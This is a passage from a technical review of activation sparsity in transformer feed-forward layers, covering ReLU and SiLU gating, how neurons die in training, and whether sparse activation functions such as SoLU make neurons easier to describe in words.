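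They also varied depth and width separately. Deeper models were sparser, and many middle layers of a 32-layer model had less than 1% of their neurons active. Widening the hidden layer lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised the number of active neurons. A wider layer can therefore be sparser by percentage and still need a longer exact description.

Li and colleagues found that ViT layers become sparse during training even when the data lacks structure for neurons to specialise in. Every layer had fewer than 10% of its neurons active when they randomised all the labels, and also when they kept the labels but replaced every image with random pixels. They then combined random images with random labels and never repeated an example, so that the model could not memorise its training set. Some middle layers then had 10% to 20% of their neurons active, still far below the 50% at the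 start of training.

The data does affect sparsity, since these changes made some layers sparser and others denser. But high sparsity is not evidence that the neurons have learned anything meaningful, because a network trained on noise is also highly sparse.

### The same layer with ReLU and with SiLU

T5 and LLaMA-2 differ in size, data, gating and activation function, so we learn little about the effect of any one of these factors by comparing the two models. Zhang and colleagues also trained four models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, using SwiGLU, ReGLU, plain ReLU and squared ReLU. SwiGLU and ReGLU differ only in the gate's activation function. At equal thresholded sparsity, the SwiGLU model had a larger error than the ReGLU model, so ReLU's hard cut-off made the layer easier to truncate in this comparison.

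Gating seems to have mattered less. At 95% sparsity, plain ReLU and ReGLU both had a CETT of roughly 0.4, while squared ReLU had half that. Squaring widens the gap between large and small activations, which concentrates the output in fewer neurons without setting any more of them to zero. Benchmark scores began to fall faster for all four functions once the CETT passed about 0.2.

Luo and colleagues followed this difference through training. Their models had 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and gated layers throughout, with either a ReLU or a SiLU gate. To make the error bound comparable between models, they raised the CETT until each model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 1% on held-out text. They set the bound using the last five checkpoints and applied it to the earlier ones as well.

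If A is the share of active neurons and D is the number of training tokens in billions, the fitted curves are

A_ReLU(D) = exp(−cD^α + b) + A₀

A_SiLU(D) = −c/D^α + A₀

All the constants except b are positive. A₀ is the share that the model approaches with unlimited data. The ReLU curve falls towards it from above, and the SiLU curve rises towards it from below. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, the fitted coefficients give these values:

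| Training tokens | Active with a ReLU gate | Active with a SiLU gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.8% | 32.4% |
| 100 billion | 9.2% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 billion | 7.8% | 38.1% |
| Limit | 7.8% | 38.2% |

With more training data, the number of active neurons falls in the ReLU model and rises in the SiLU model, but both changes are modest. The ReLU model already has about a third as many active neurons as the SiLU model at 10 billion tokens, and the ratio approaches a fifth as the data grows without bound. The two models score similarly on the benchmarks.

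Luo and colleagues then trained a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters on nearly 800 billion tokens. The same kind of curve fitted its share of active neurons, with a limit of 6.5%. The 6.5% is a tolerant count, so the exact count would be higher.

*BitSparse* (2026) has better evidence on exact zeros in a recent model. Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU and mixes attention with another kind of sequence layer, had 92.7% zeros on average. In a much smaller transformer with squared ReLU, at 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

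Li and colleagues found that larger models were sparser, while Luo and colleagues found that size had almost no effect. In Luo and colleagues' models, between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, the limiting active share rose by 1.7 percentage points for ReLU and fell by 2.7 for SiLU. Differences in model shape probably explain the disagreement. The largest T5 models have extremely wide hidden layers, with 64 neurons per input dimension in the 11-billion-parameter version, compared with four in T5-Base. Luo and colleagues kept this ratio at 2.5 and the proportion of width to depth similar. When they varied the width-to-depth proportion in their smallest ReLU model, the deeper and narrower versions were sparser, as in T5.

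### Why training silences neurons

Since sparsity appears even with random data, Li and colleagues looked for its cause in training. They proved a result about the start of training for a ReLU layer followed by one linear layer. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) extend this result to any depth and propose a mechanism they call negative weight drift.

The argument is easiest to follow with the squared error. Let pᵢ be the pre-activation of neuron i, aᵢ = ReLU(pᵢ) its activation, vᵢ its output vector and y the target. The loss is

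L = ½‖Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y‖²

For a neuron that is on, the slope of the loss with respect to its pre-activation is

∂L/∂pᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ) − vᵢ·y

Before training, the output vectors are random and independent of the target, so vᵢ·y averages to zero. The neuron's own term in the sum, aᵢ‖vᵢ‖², is positive. The other terms cannot cancel it on average, because every aⱼ is zero or positive and the average of vᵢ·vⱼ is never negative. The expected slope is therefore positive, so gradient descent pushes the pre-activation down.

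A neuron with a random output vector adds noise to the output. Until the network has learned which outputs are useful, it can lower its error by reducing this noise.

If more ReLU layers follow, vᵢ stands for the combined effect of all the later weights on the output. Two neurons whose signals pass through the same later ReLUs tend to have slightly similar effects, so the average of vᵢ·vⱼ can be above zero. Li and colleagues assumed that this average was zero, but Shvetsov and colleagues allow it to be positive, which strengthens the push.

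The slope with respect to one of the neuron's input weights is ∂L/∂pᵢ times the input that the weight multiplies. If that input comes from an earlier ReLU layer, it is zero or positive, so both factors are non-negative on average and the update lowers the weight. The average over many inputs also includes a term for the correlation between the two factors, but in a small image classifier Shvetsov and colleagues measured this term to be three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the average weight.

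Negative weights applied to non-negative inputs give negative pre-activations, which ReLU turns into zeros. Most of the weights' drift toward negative values happens in the first training steps, when the error is largest, and the weights then stay shifted.

### What the theorem covers

The proof covers ReLU networks with random, zero-mean weights at initialisation and no normalisation that subtracts the mean. The result is exact for squared error, but for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, it is an approximation that holds while the network's outputs are near zero. Shvetsov and colleagues argue informally that the effect persists, because the gradients have become small by the time the output vectors line up with the targets.

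The evidence for GELU and SiLU comes from experiments, not a proof. In a five-layer network trained on random numbers, weights drifted negative with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, but less with the two smooth functions, GELU and SiLU, whose outputs can be negative. The same drift appeared in ResNet-18, an image model, and in a speech model. In MaxViT-Tiny, an image transformer, weights drifted negative with ReLU but slightly positive with GELU and SiLU. About 70% of its pre-activations were still negative with either smooth function, so a negative average weight cannot be the only cause of negative pre-activations.

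In most of the other networks, 60% to 80% of pre-activations were negative. In ResNet-18, only about 44% were, because it normalises each neuron's pre-activations to an average of zero just before the activation function. LayerNorm, which instead subtracts the mean from the vector entering each weight matrix, lowered the share only from 71% to 69% in a plain multilayer network with ReLU.

GPT-nano, a language model with 124 million parameters, had the highest shares of negative pre-activations: 89.0% with ReLU and 89.3% with GELU. With ReLU, about 89% of its neurons therefore output zero on an average token. Because nearly the same share of pre-activations is negative with either function, the difference in exact sparsity in this model comes only from what each function does to a negative number. Li and colleagues had already found that the pre-activations of BERT, an earlier text model,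 shifted negative with GELU much as they did with ReLU.

An experiment by Shvetsov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced GELU with ReLU in a trained MaxViT-Tiny and fine-tuned it for one epoch. The share of zeros rose from 1.5% to 74%, while the share of negative pre-activations rose only from 70.5% to 74%.

The argument has a gap when applied to transformers, though. In the multilayer network, the first layer's weights did not drift, because its input data had both positive and negative values. The neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layer also receive inputs of both signs, from the normalised residual stream. ReLU's non-negative output goes to the weights of the output vectors, which don't determine whether the layer's own neurons fire.

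The downward push on the pre-activations still applies. Training could lower a neuron's pre-activations by reducing its bias, if it has one, or by turning its input weights against whatever direction most inputs share. This could plausibly make transformer layers sparse, but it differs from a general drift of weights below zero.

Early drift also doesn't explain the curves that Luo and colleagues fitted. It might account for the large number of negative pre-activations early on, but not for why SiLU layers then become less sparse over the next hundred billion tokens while ReLU layers become sparser. SiLU neurons may learn to use their small negative outputs, which ReLU neurons don't have, but none of these experiments tests this.

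### How much sparsity can a network take?

Shvetsov and colleagues tested whether natural sparsity is harmless or already limits the network's performance. They imposed different amounts of sparsity during training in 79 configurations of four kinds of network: multilayer networks, ResNet-18, MaxViT-Tiny and GPT-nano. One method keeps only the largest activations after GELU. The other uses ReLU and subtracts a chosen percentile, instead of the mean, from the pre-activations. Subtracting the 75th percentile, for example, leaves about 75% of them below zero.

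They divided each score by the best score for the same architecture and method, and fitted one curve to all the results:

relative performance = 0.978 − 0.635 s^16.72

where s is the sparsity. The large exponent makes the curve almost flat at first and very steep at the end. It has lost 0.2 percentage points at 70% sparsity, 1.5 at 80%, 11 at 90% and 27 at 95%. Shvetsov and colleagues summarise this as a sharp decline beyond about 70%, although on their own curve most of the decline comes after 80%.

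The average also hides large differences between networks. These are the results for the method that keeps the largest activations after GELU:

| Network | Keeping 90% | Keeping 25% | Keeping 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer network, accuracy | 51.6% | 41.1% | 10.0% |
| The same with a skip connection, accuracy | 47.4% | 41.9% | 32.7% |
| ResNet-18, accuracy | 94.6% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| MaxViT-Tiny, accuracy | 70.3% | 69.4% | 67.6% |
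| GPT-nano, loss (lower is better) | 3.279 | 3.277 | 3.286 |

The plain multilayer network falls to chance performance, while GPT-nano hardly changes. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, probably explain part of the difference, since adding one helped the multilayer network a good deal. The curve accounts for only 57% of the variation in the pooled results. The one language model in the study was nearly as good at 91% sparsity, so 70% is not a limit for language models. Its ReLU version settled at about 89% on its own.

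This 70% matches the figure for LLaMA-2 only by coincidence. Zhang and colleagues removed neurons from LLaMA-2 after it had been trained with all of them, while the networks here were trained with the sparsity in place and could adapt to it.

### Current gated models

Recent open models mostly have smooth gates, so their sparsity depends on a tolerance. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the tolerance by how much accuracy the model loses, without retraining it. On each token they keep the fewest activations whose absolute values add up to a fraction p of the total. They lower p until average accuracy on nine tasks falls below 99% of its original value, and call the highest sparsity before that point the critical sparsity.

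They tried this on the gate value alone and on the product of gate and projection.

| Model | Critical sparsity, product | Critical sparsity, gate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 40% |

In all of these models, a neuron's gate value is a poor guide to how much the neuron matters. A description that lists only the neurons with large gate values would need many more neurons for the same accuracy. The table doesn't show whether GELU or SiLU is sparser, because Gemma 3 uses GELU gates and the others use SiLU, but the families also differ in data, shape and training.

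Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models generally tolerate more sparsity, with exceptions such as Qwen2.5 3B, which tolerates more (71%) than the 7B and 32B versions. But Zhang and colleagues found that SwiGLU versions of LLaMA-2 from 7 to 70 billion parameters behaved similarly. Zhang and colleagues fixed the error in the layer's output, while Szatkowski and colleagues fixed the model's accuracy, so part of the increase with size may only mean that larger models lose less accuracy from errors. Consistent with this, Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models kept their accuracy at a lower p, that is, with a smaller fraction of the total activation.

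*Prox* (2026) gives an idea of why dropping 70% of the neurons costs so little. In representative layers of Qwen3-8B, the products roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. If one drops the smallest fraction p of the values from such a distribution, the rest keep a share of the squared total equal to

(1 − p)(1 + a + a²/2), with a = −ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.7 this is 88%. A normal distribution would keep about 78%. Neither figure accounts for the lengths or directions of the output vectors, so neither translates directly into a CETT.

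How sparsity varies with depth differs between models. T5 was densest at its ends, but Szatkowski and colleagues found the early and late layers to be the sparsest in LLaDA-8B, which has Llama 3's architecture and generates text by gradually filling in masked words. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which splits each feed-forward layer into 128 smaller ones and uses eight per token, average critical sparsity was fairly stable from layer to layer, although individual small layers stood out. Sparsity also varies between layers under the hard cut-off. When Zhang and colleagues set their 1.3-billion-parameter ReGLU model to about 95% sparsity overall, the active share was 1% in some layers and 9% in others.

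Averages over tokens hide even more variation. *BitSparse* reports that Nemotron-H's sparsity on the densest of 256 evaluation batches was less than one percentage point below its mean, but each batch averages over many tokens. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained for extreme sparsity had fewer than 30 active neurons per layer on average, but the maximum within a layer was often more than ten times that layer's mean. The description of a layer can therefore be ten times longer for one token than for a typical token.

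## What do dead and rarely firing neurons do to a description?

If 95% of a layer's activations are zero, 95% of its neurons might be dead, or every neuron might fire on a different 5% of the tokens. The average sparsity and the length of the exact formula near one input are the same in both cases. A description can leave out the dead neurons in the first case, but in the second it has to explain the limited set of inputs on which each neuron fires.

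### How a ReLU neuron dies

Training changes a neuron's weights in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to them. Let z be the neuron's pre-activation on one token, a its activation, v its output vector, and δ the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Then

slope for the input weights = f′(z) (v·δ) x

slope for the output vector = a δ

With ReLU, both f′(z) and a are zero when z is negative, so a neuron learns only from tokens on which it fires. A neuron that doesn't fire in one batch can fire in the next and learn again. But if its pre-activation is negative on all the training data, no gradient reaches it and it is dead. The same happens in a ReGLU layer when a neuron's gate pre-activation is always negative.

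A neuron can end up in this state if its inputs have a large average in common. Writing μ for the average input,

z = (k·μ + b) + k·(x − μ)

The part in brackets is an offset that is the same for every token. If it is far below zero and the second part varies little, the neuron never fires. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) connects neuron death in reinforcement-learning networks to this offset. It also cites Simon, Adams and Zou, who found that subtracting the average input removes most of the units that are dead at the start of training in sparse autoencoders.

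A silent neuron can become active later, because earlier parts of the network keep learning and change its inputs. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model in which 12% of the last layer's neurons were silent on the first batch but active at the end of training. The learning rate peaked in the first 8,000 steps, but few neurons fell silent then and many did soon afterwards. Wild and Anderson therefore question the usual view that neurons die by accident, when an unusual batch causes a large update.

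### Why smooth functions leave a way back

GELU and SiLU have a slope for negative inputs too, so a neuron that has drifted below zero still receives a gradient.

| Pre-activation | −1 | −3 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of GELU | −0.083 | −0.012 | −0.000007 |
| Slope of SiLU | 0.072 | −0.088 | −0.027 |

At a pre-activation of −5, GELU's slope is so small that the neuron is hardly more likely to recover than with ReLU. At −3 the slope is negative, so if a higher activation would reduce the loss, gradient descent pushes the pre-activation further down. The neuron can still recover, because its output vector also receives a gradient and can reverse direction, after which raising the pre-activation may reduce the loss.

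A network can have this benefit and keep exact zeros. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) uses ReLU to compute the network's output but substitutes the slope of a smooth function when computing gradients. This greatly reduced neuron death in a ten-layer network deliberately set up to fail.

### Dead neurons in smooth layers

A GELU or SiLU neuron almost never outputs exactly zero, so calling it dead requires a threshold. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a separate criterion for each function, such as an output near zero for ReLU and one that is small relative to the batch for SiLU.

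Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, looked for dead neurons in recent models trained with Muon, a popular optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). They count a neuron as dead if its average activation is below 5% of the layer's median and its leverage is below 1% of the average. Leverage determines how large an update Muon gives a neuron's input weights. They chose these thresholds to fit the dead neurons in models they had trained themselves.

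In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters and GEGLU layers, about 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons were dead, mostly in the first ten layers. In the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, about 2,340 of 8,192 neurons (29%) were dead. More than 99% of the dead neurons were the same on web text, code and mathematics, so they were not neurons that fire on only one of these kinds of text.

The optimiser seems to be the main cause here. Muon replaces the matrix of accumulated gradients with a nearby matrix whose singular values are all 1. Dewulf and colleagues prove that

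size of a neuron's update ≤ size of its gradient / smallest singular value of the gradient matrix

A neuron with a small gradient gets a small update, unless the smallest singular value is also small. The neuron then learns slowly, contributes little and keeps receiving small gradients. Giving every neuron an update of equal size eliminated the dead neurons and lowered a 340-million-parameter model's loss from 2.591 to 2.561. The same pattern appeared with SwiGLU and squared ReLU, so a smooth cut-off doesn't prevent neuron death.

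Deleting these neurons changes the output, but probably very little. If all output vectors have the same length and independent directions, the 29% of neurons in Laguna's first layer that are dead contribute at most about 0.14% of the output's squared length.

### Dead neurons in ReLU language models

Some older ReLU models have far more dead neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of plain ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts, computer code and court opinions, and recorded which neurons fired.

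In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead, meaning they never fired. Larger models had more dead neurons, and the rest fired less often. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and in the layers that had the most of them, the remaining neurons also fired least often.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has more than enough neurons for them. Later layers handle finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons. But the 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. It is the only one that applies normalisation after each block instead of before, so such design details can matter a lot.

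An experiment by Wild and Anderson also counts against the idea that unused neurons are surplus. They trained a model with 32,768 neurons per layer, then a second one in which each layer had only as many neurons as the same layer had ended up using in the first model. The second model left similar fractions of its neurons unused, with only 18% active in the first layer, and performed substantially worse. If the first model's unused neurons had been surplus, the second should have used nearly all of its own. Wild and Anderson suggest that each layer can use only a certain fraction of its randomly initialised neurons, so a wider layer starts with more usable ones.

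The number of dead neurons also depends on the training settings. When Wild and Anderson lowered the peak learning rate from 0.003 to 0.001, the share of first-layer neurons in use rose from 13% to 37%.

### What deleting a dead neuron saves

Starting with fewer neurons was harmful, but removing the unused ones later was not. After 50,000 of a million training steps, Wild and Anderson permanently switched off every neuron that was inactive on one batch, about 30% of the total. Accuracy over the rest of training was statistically the same as without the change. When they switched off a random 30% instead, performance collapsed.

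Deleting a neuron that never fires on any input leaves the network's output unchanged. A neuron whose output is always the same nonzero number can also be deleted, because its constant contribution can move into the biases of the next layer, as *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes. *Can Unstructured Pruning Reduce the Depth in Deep Neural Networks?* (2023) points out that a ReLU neuron that always fires is linear, so the next layer can absorb it.

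How much deleting dead neurons shortens a description depends on the kind of description. Consider a plain layer with 1,024 inputs and outputs and 4,096 neurons, of which 70% are dead and 41 fire on an average token. Deleting the dead neurons reduces the number of weights from 8.4 million to 2.5 million. It also removes 70% of the inequalities that define the region where an exact formula holds. But the formula stays the same, and the number of bits needed to specify which neurons are active falls only from about 330 to 260.

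### Neurons that detect a single token

Many of the living neurons in OPT's early layers fire on very few words. Voita and colleagues identified what they call token detectors in three steps, using more than 5 million tokens:

1. They selected neurons for which five or fewer distinct tokens account for at least 95% of the firings.
2. Of these tokens, they kept those on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time.
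3. They counted the neuron as a token detector if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its firings.

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors. Most of them respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it do not.

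The description "fires on the word 'title'" is short, and the criteria guarantee that it accounts for at least 95% of the neuron's firings, though the rest may have some other cause.

Voita and colleagues also measured how these neurons affect the output by comparing each neuron's output vector with the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary. The neuron that detects "weather" raises the scores of likely next words such as "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors similarly lower the scores of the tokens that activate them, plausibly because the model has to turn a representation of the current word into a prediction of the next one.

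This suppression may not be typical of early layers in current models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 models with SwiGLU or GEGLU layers. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to strengthen the direction they detect, and only those in later layers tended to remove it. Both results can hold because only 0.2% of OPT-66B's roughly 2.4 million neurons are token detectors, but this also means that such neat descriptions cover very little of the model.

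Some neurons can be described briefly by where in the text they fire. In the smallest OPT model, ten neurons in the second layer fire only at certain positions, regardless of the content, and together they cover every position. The passages that activate them therefore have no common theme to find.

### How long must a neuron be silent to count as dead?

Voita and colleagues acknowledge that their dead neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. If a neuron fires on a fraction p of tokens, independently each time, the probability that it stays silent on n tokens is

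(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a neuron fires independently on each token with probability p, the chance that it stays silent for n tokens is about e^(-pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Silence on 20 million tokens gives 95% confidence only that the neuron fires on fewer than 1.5 tokens in 10 million. At that rate, it would still fire 150,000 times in a trillion tokens.

The real limit is weaker, because tokens aren't independent. A neuron for a rare medical term might fire ten times in one article and never in thousands of others, so the number of documents matters as well as the number of tokens. The limit also applies only to text like the sample, not to a language or file format that the sample left out.

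Smaller samples give much weaker evidence that a neuron is dead. Wild and Anderson used batches of 8,192 tokens, and a neuron that is silent on one such batch could still fire once in 2,700 tokens on average. The least active neuron that Li and colleagues found in T5's first layer fired on about 0.001% of tokens, so a batch of this size would miss it 92% of the time. Sparse autoencoder training has the same problem. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that rare features are often labelled dead when activations are counted on single batches, and uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens instead.

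The number of neurons that fired exactly once gives a rough idea of how much a sample has missed. If 200 neurons in a layer fired once in 20 million tokens, we should expect the neurons that didn't fire at all to fire about 200 times in total over the next 20 million.

In a layer with biases, the weights are sometimes enough to prove that a neuron is dead. Layer normalisation limits the length of a d-dimensional input to √d, so a neuron with input weights k and bias b can never fire if b < −√d‖k‖, where k and b include the normalisation's own scale and shift. Without biases, no such proof is possible. Negating an input flips the sign of every pre-activation, so any neuron with nonzero weights fires on some vector, and it is dead only if the model never produces such a vector.

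Average measures of faithfulness also can't show whether a rarely firing neuron is important. A description that omits a neuron firing once in 10 million tokens scores almost perfectly, even if the neuron has a large effect when it fires. Studies of rare words may not help either. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), which looks for neurons that matter for rare tokens, excludes the rarest tokens because they behave inconsistently.

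### Dead neurons or neurons taking turns?

To separate the two sources of sparsity, we can divide the share of neurons that fire on an average token by the share that fire at all. The result is how often a living neuron fires. For the model that Wild and Anderson trained, it gives:

| Layer | Fire on an average token | Fire at least once in a batch | Average firing rate of those that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
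| 1 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

The first and last layers have almost the same sparsity per token. But most of the first layer's sparsity comes from neurons that never fired in the batch, and the rest fire on nearly a third of all tokens. A sentence describing when one of them fires would have to cover a very wide variety of text. In the last layer, almost every neuron is in use and each fires on about 3% of tokens, so a description of one would have much less text to cover. Layers in which researchers impose sparsity can also contain many dead neurons. For example, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reports that over 30% of neurons became permanently inactive when training included a penalty on activations.

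In T5, where different neurons fire on different tokens, Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in the first layer. In that layer, 99% of neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens, and the other layers looked similar. This pattern doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a simple description. A neuron that fires on 5% of their 410,000 tokens fires about 20,000 times, and we can't tell from its firing rate alone whether those tokens have anything in common.

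## Does changing the activation function alone make neurons easier to describe in words?

A few studies have changed little besides the activation function and looked at whether the tokens on which a neuron fires have anything in common. SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons easier to describe, made more neurons look coherent when they fired strongly, but its designers later lost confidence in that measure. The best evidence on ReLU and GELU comes from small models trained on chess games, and it is mixed.

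### SoLU

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, designed SoLU (softmax linear unit) to discourage polysemantic neurons. They started from GELU, which is roughly x·σ(1.7x), and replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

Here x is the vector of all the layer's pre-activations. The softmax gives each neuron a positive share, and the shares add up to 1, so a neuron's output depends on how its pre-activation compares with the others. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with four neurons, using rounded values:

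| Pre-activations | SoLU output |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

Large values suppress small ones. A feature on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors putting each feature on its own neuron.

SoLU has no hard cut-off, and the zeros in the first row are rounded from about 0.02. Experiments with SoLU therefore test whether concentrating activity in a few neurons helps, not whether exact zeros help.

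SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as standard models 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues removed this drop by adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, which subtracts the vector's mean and rescales the result to a standard length. With this change, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters matched standard models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

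### Rating 660 neurons blind

Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models that included the LayerNorm with standard models, using one of each at 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 random neurons from each of the ten models, and some of the authors rated them without knowing which model each neuron came from. Raters spent one to two minutes on each neuron and typically saw 20 passages on which it fired strongly, with the firing tokens shaded by strength. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

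| Model size | Standard model | SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The four smaller model sizes together give 240 neurons for each activation function, so a gain of 25 points is more than five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. At 64 layers the gain is only about one standard error, so it could be zero. But the samples are also too small to show that the benefit shrinks with model size. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent subtler ideas, which take more than two minutes to recognise, or that something about training deep models weakens SoLU's effect.

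They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the standard model's and the SoLU model's. The activation function alone may therefore account for only about half of the gain, though a sample of 60 is too small to estimate the proportion precisely.

The three raters also differed in how strict they were. One rater found about 20% of the neurons in the standard models interpretable and the other two raters found 40%, but all three found about 60% interpretable with SoLU. The stricter rater was less willing to ignore weak firing.

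Some of the neurons were very easy to describe. One in the single-layer model fires on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Its output vector raises the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowers that of common English words, which supports this interpretation independently of the passages that activate the neuron. In the larger models, three neurons each respond to the word "die" in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans), and another responds to numbers only when they count people. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress with early-layer neurons in standard models before they turned to SoLU.

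*Neuron to Graph* (2023) presents an automatic method for interpreting neurons. It too uses a SoLU model, with six layers, because its neurons are reputed to have a single meaning. The method also starts from the 20 examples that activate each neuron most strongly.

### What the extra LayerNorm lets through

The raters looked at activations before the extra LayerNorm, but the rest of the model receives them after it. This matters because multiplying LayerNorm's input by a positive number doesn't change its output. SoLU divides every entry by the same sum of exponentials, and LayerNorm cancels this division:

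LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · eˣ)

A model that applied the simpler function x·eˣ to each neuron separately would therefore behave identically. The shared softmax sum changes only the numbers that a rater sees.

SoLU turns the pre-activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1) into vectors of length 3.8 and 0.63, so the second looks like faint background activity. After LayerNorm (leaving out its learned scale and shift), both have length 2, and the second is again (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature spread over many neurons can therefore be almost invisible to the rater and still reach the next step at full strength, as long as no neuron fires strongly on the same token.

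One author looked for such hidden features in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and not blind, but its result fits the performance results. SoLU alone made the models worse, and they recovered once spread-out features could pass through. Elhage and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence for superposition, and suspect that SoLU made some features clearer by hiding others.

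SoLU still changes what a model learns. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) joined the first part of one small model to the last part of another with a trained linear map. Joining a SoLU model to a GELU model, in either order, gave a higher loss than joining two GELU models. The internal representations of SoLU and GELU models therefore differ, even though the models perform almost equally on tests of ability. The experiment did not measure which model is easier to describe.

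### Strong firing is a poor guide

After publishing the study, Elhage and colleagues added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only whether it has one meaning when it fires strongly. The researchers had hoped that such a neuron would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to give neurons one meaning when they fire strongly. SoLU models are designed this way, so the measure probably favours them.

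*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron in a small GELU model that fires on many unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". But in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were the letters "he" in German words starting with "Schönhe". That is exactly 80%, so a rater following the SoLU study's rule would have marked this neuron as interpretable.

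A neuron's weak activations together seem to have a large effect on the model. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted combination of several concepts, which makes the description longer. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, in *Beyond Top Activations*, criticize crowdsourced ratings of explanations for usually covering only the inputs with the highest activations.

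In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2 and to score the explanations. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, and even that score means only that the explanation covers most of the neuron's strongest firing. In its summary of the work, OpenAI says that training models with different activation functions improved the scores, but doesn't say by how much. The scores also depend on the explainer. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) significantly improved the explanations just by putting the prompt into a more natural format.

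### Swapping GELU for ReLU in a chess model

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a hard cut-off in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They trained eight-layer models to predict the next character in written records of chess games, and compared the neurons in the sixth layer with the board. Chess provides a fixed list of 768 statements to look for, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "a white knight is on f3".

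Their first measure, coverage, finds the neuron and the firing threshold that best detect each statement. It scores each such detector with F1, which combines precision (how often the statement is true when the neuron fires) and recall (how often the neuron fires when the statement is true):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage is the average of the 768 best scores. The other measure, reconstruction, uses only detectors with at least 95% precision. It predicts a piece wherever one of them fires, then computes the F1 score of the predicted board against the real one.

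The main experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of eight smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks two of them for each token. Yang and colleagues varied the experts' activation function and the router. The router they designed tends to pick experts that will have few active neurons.

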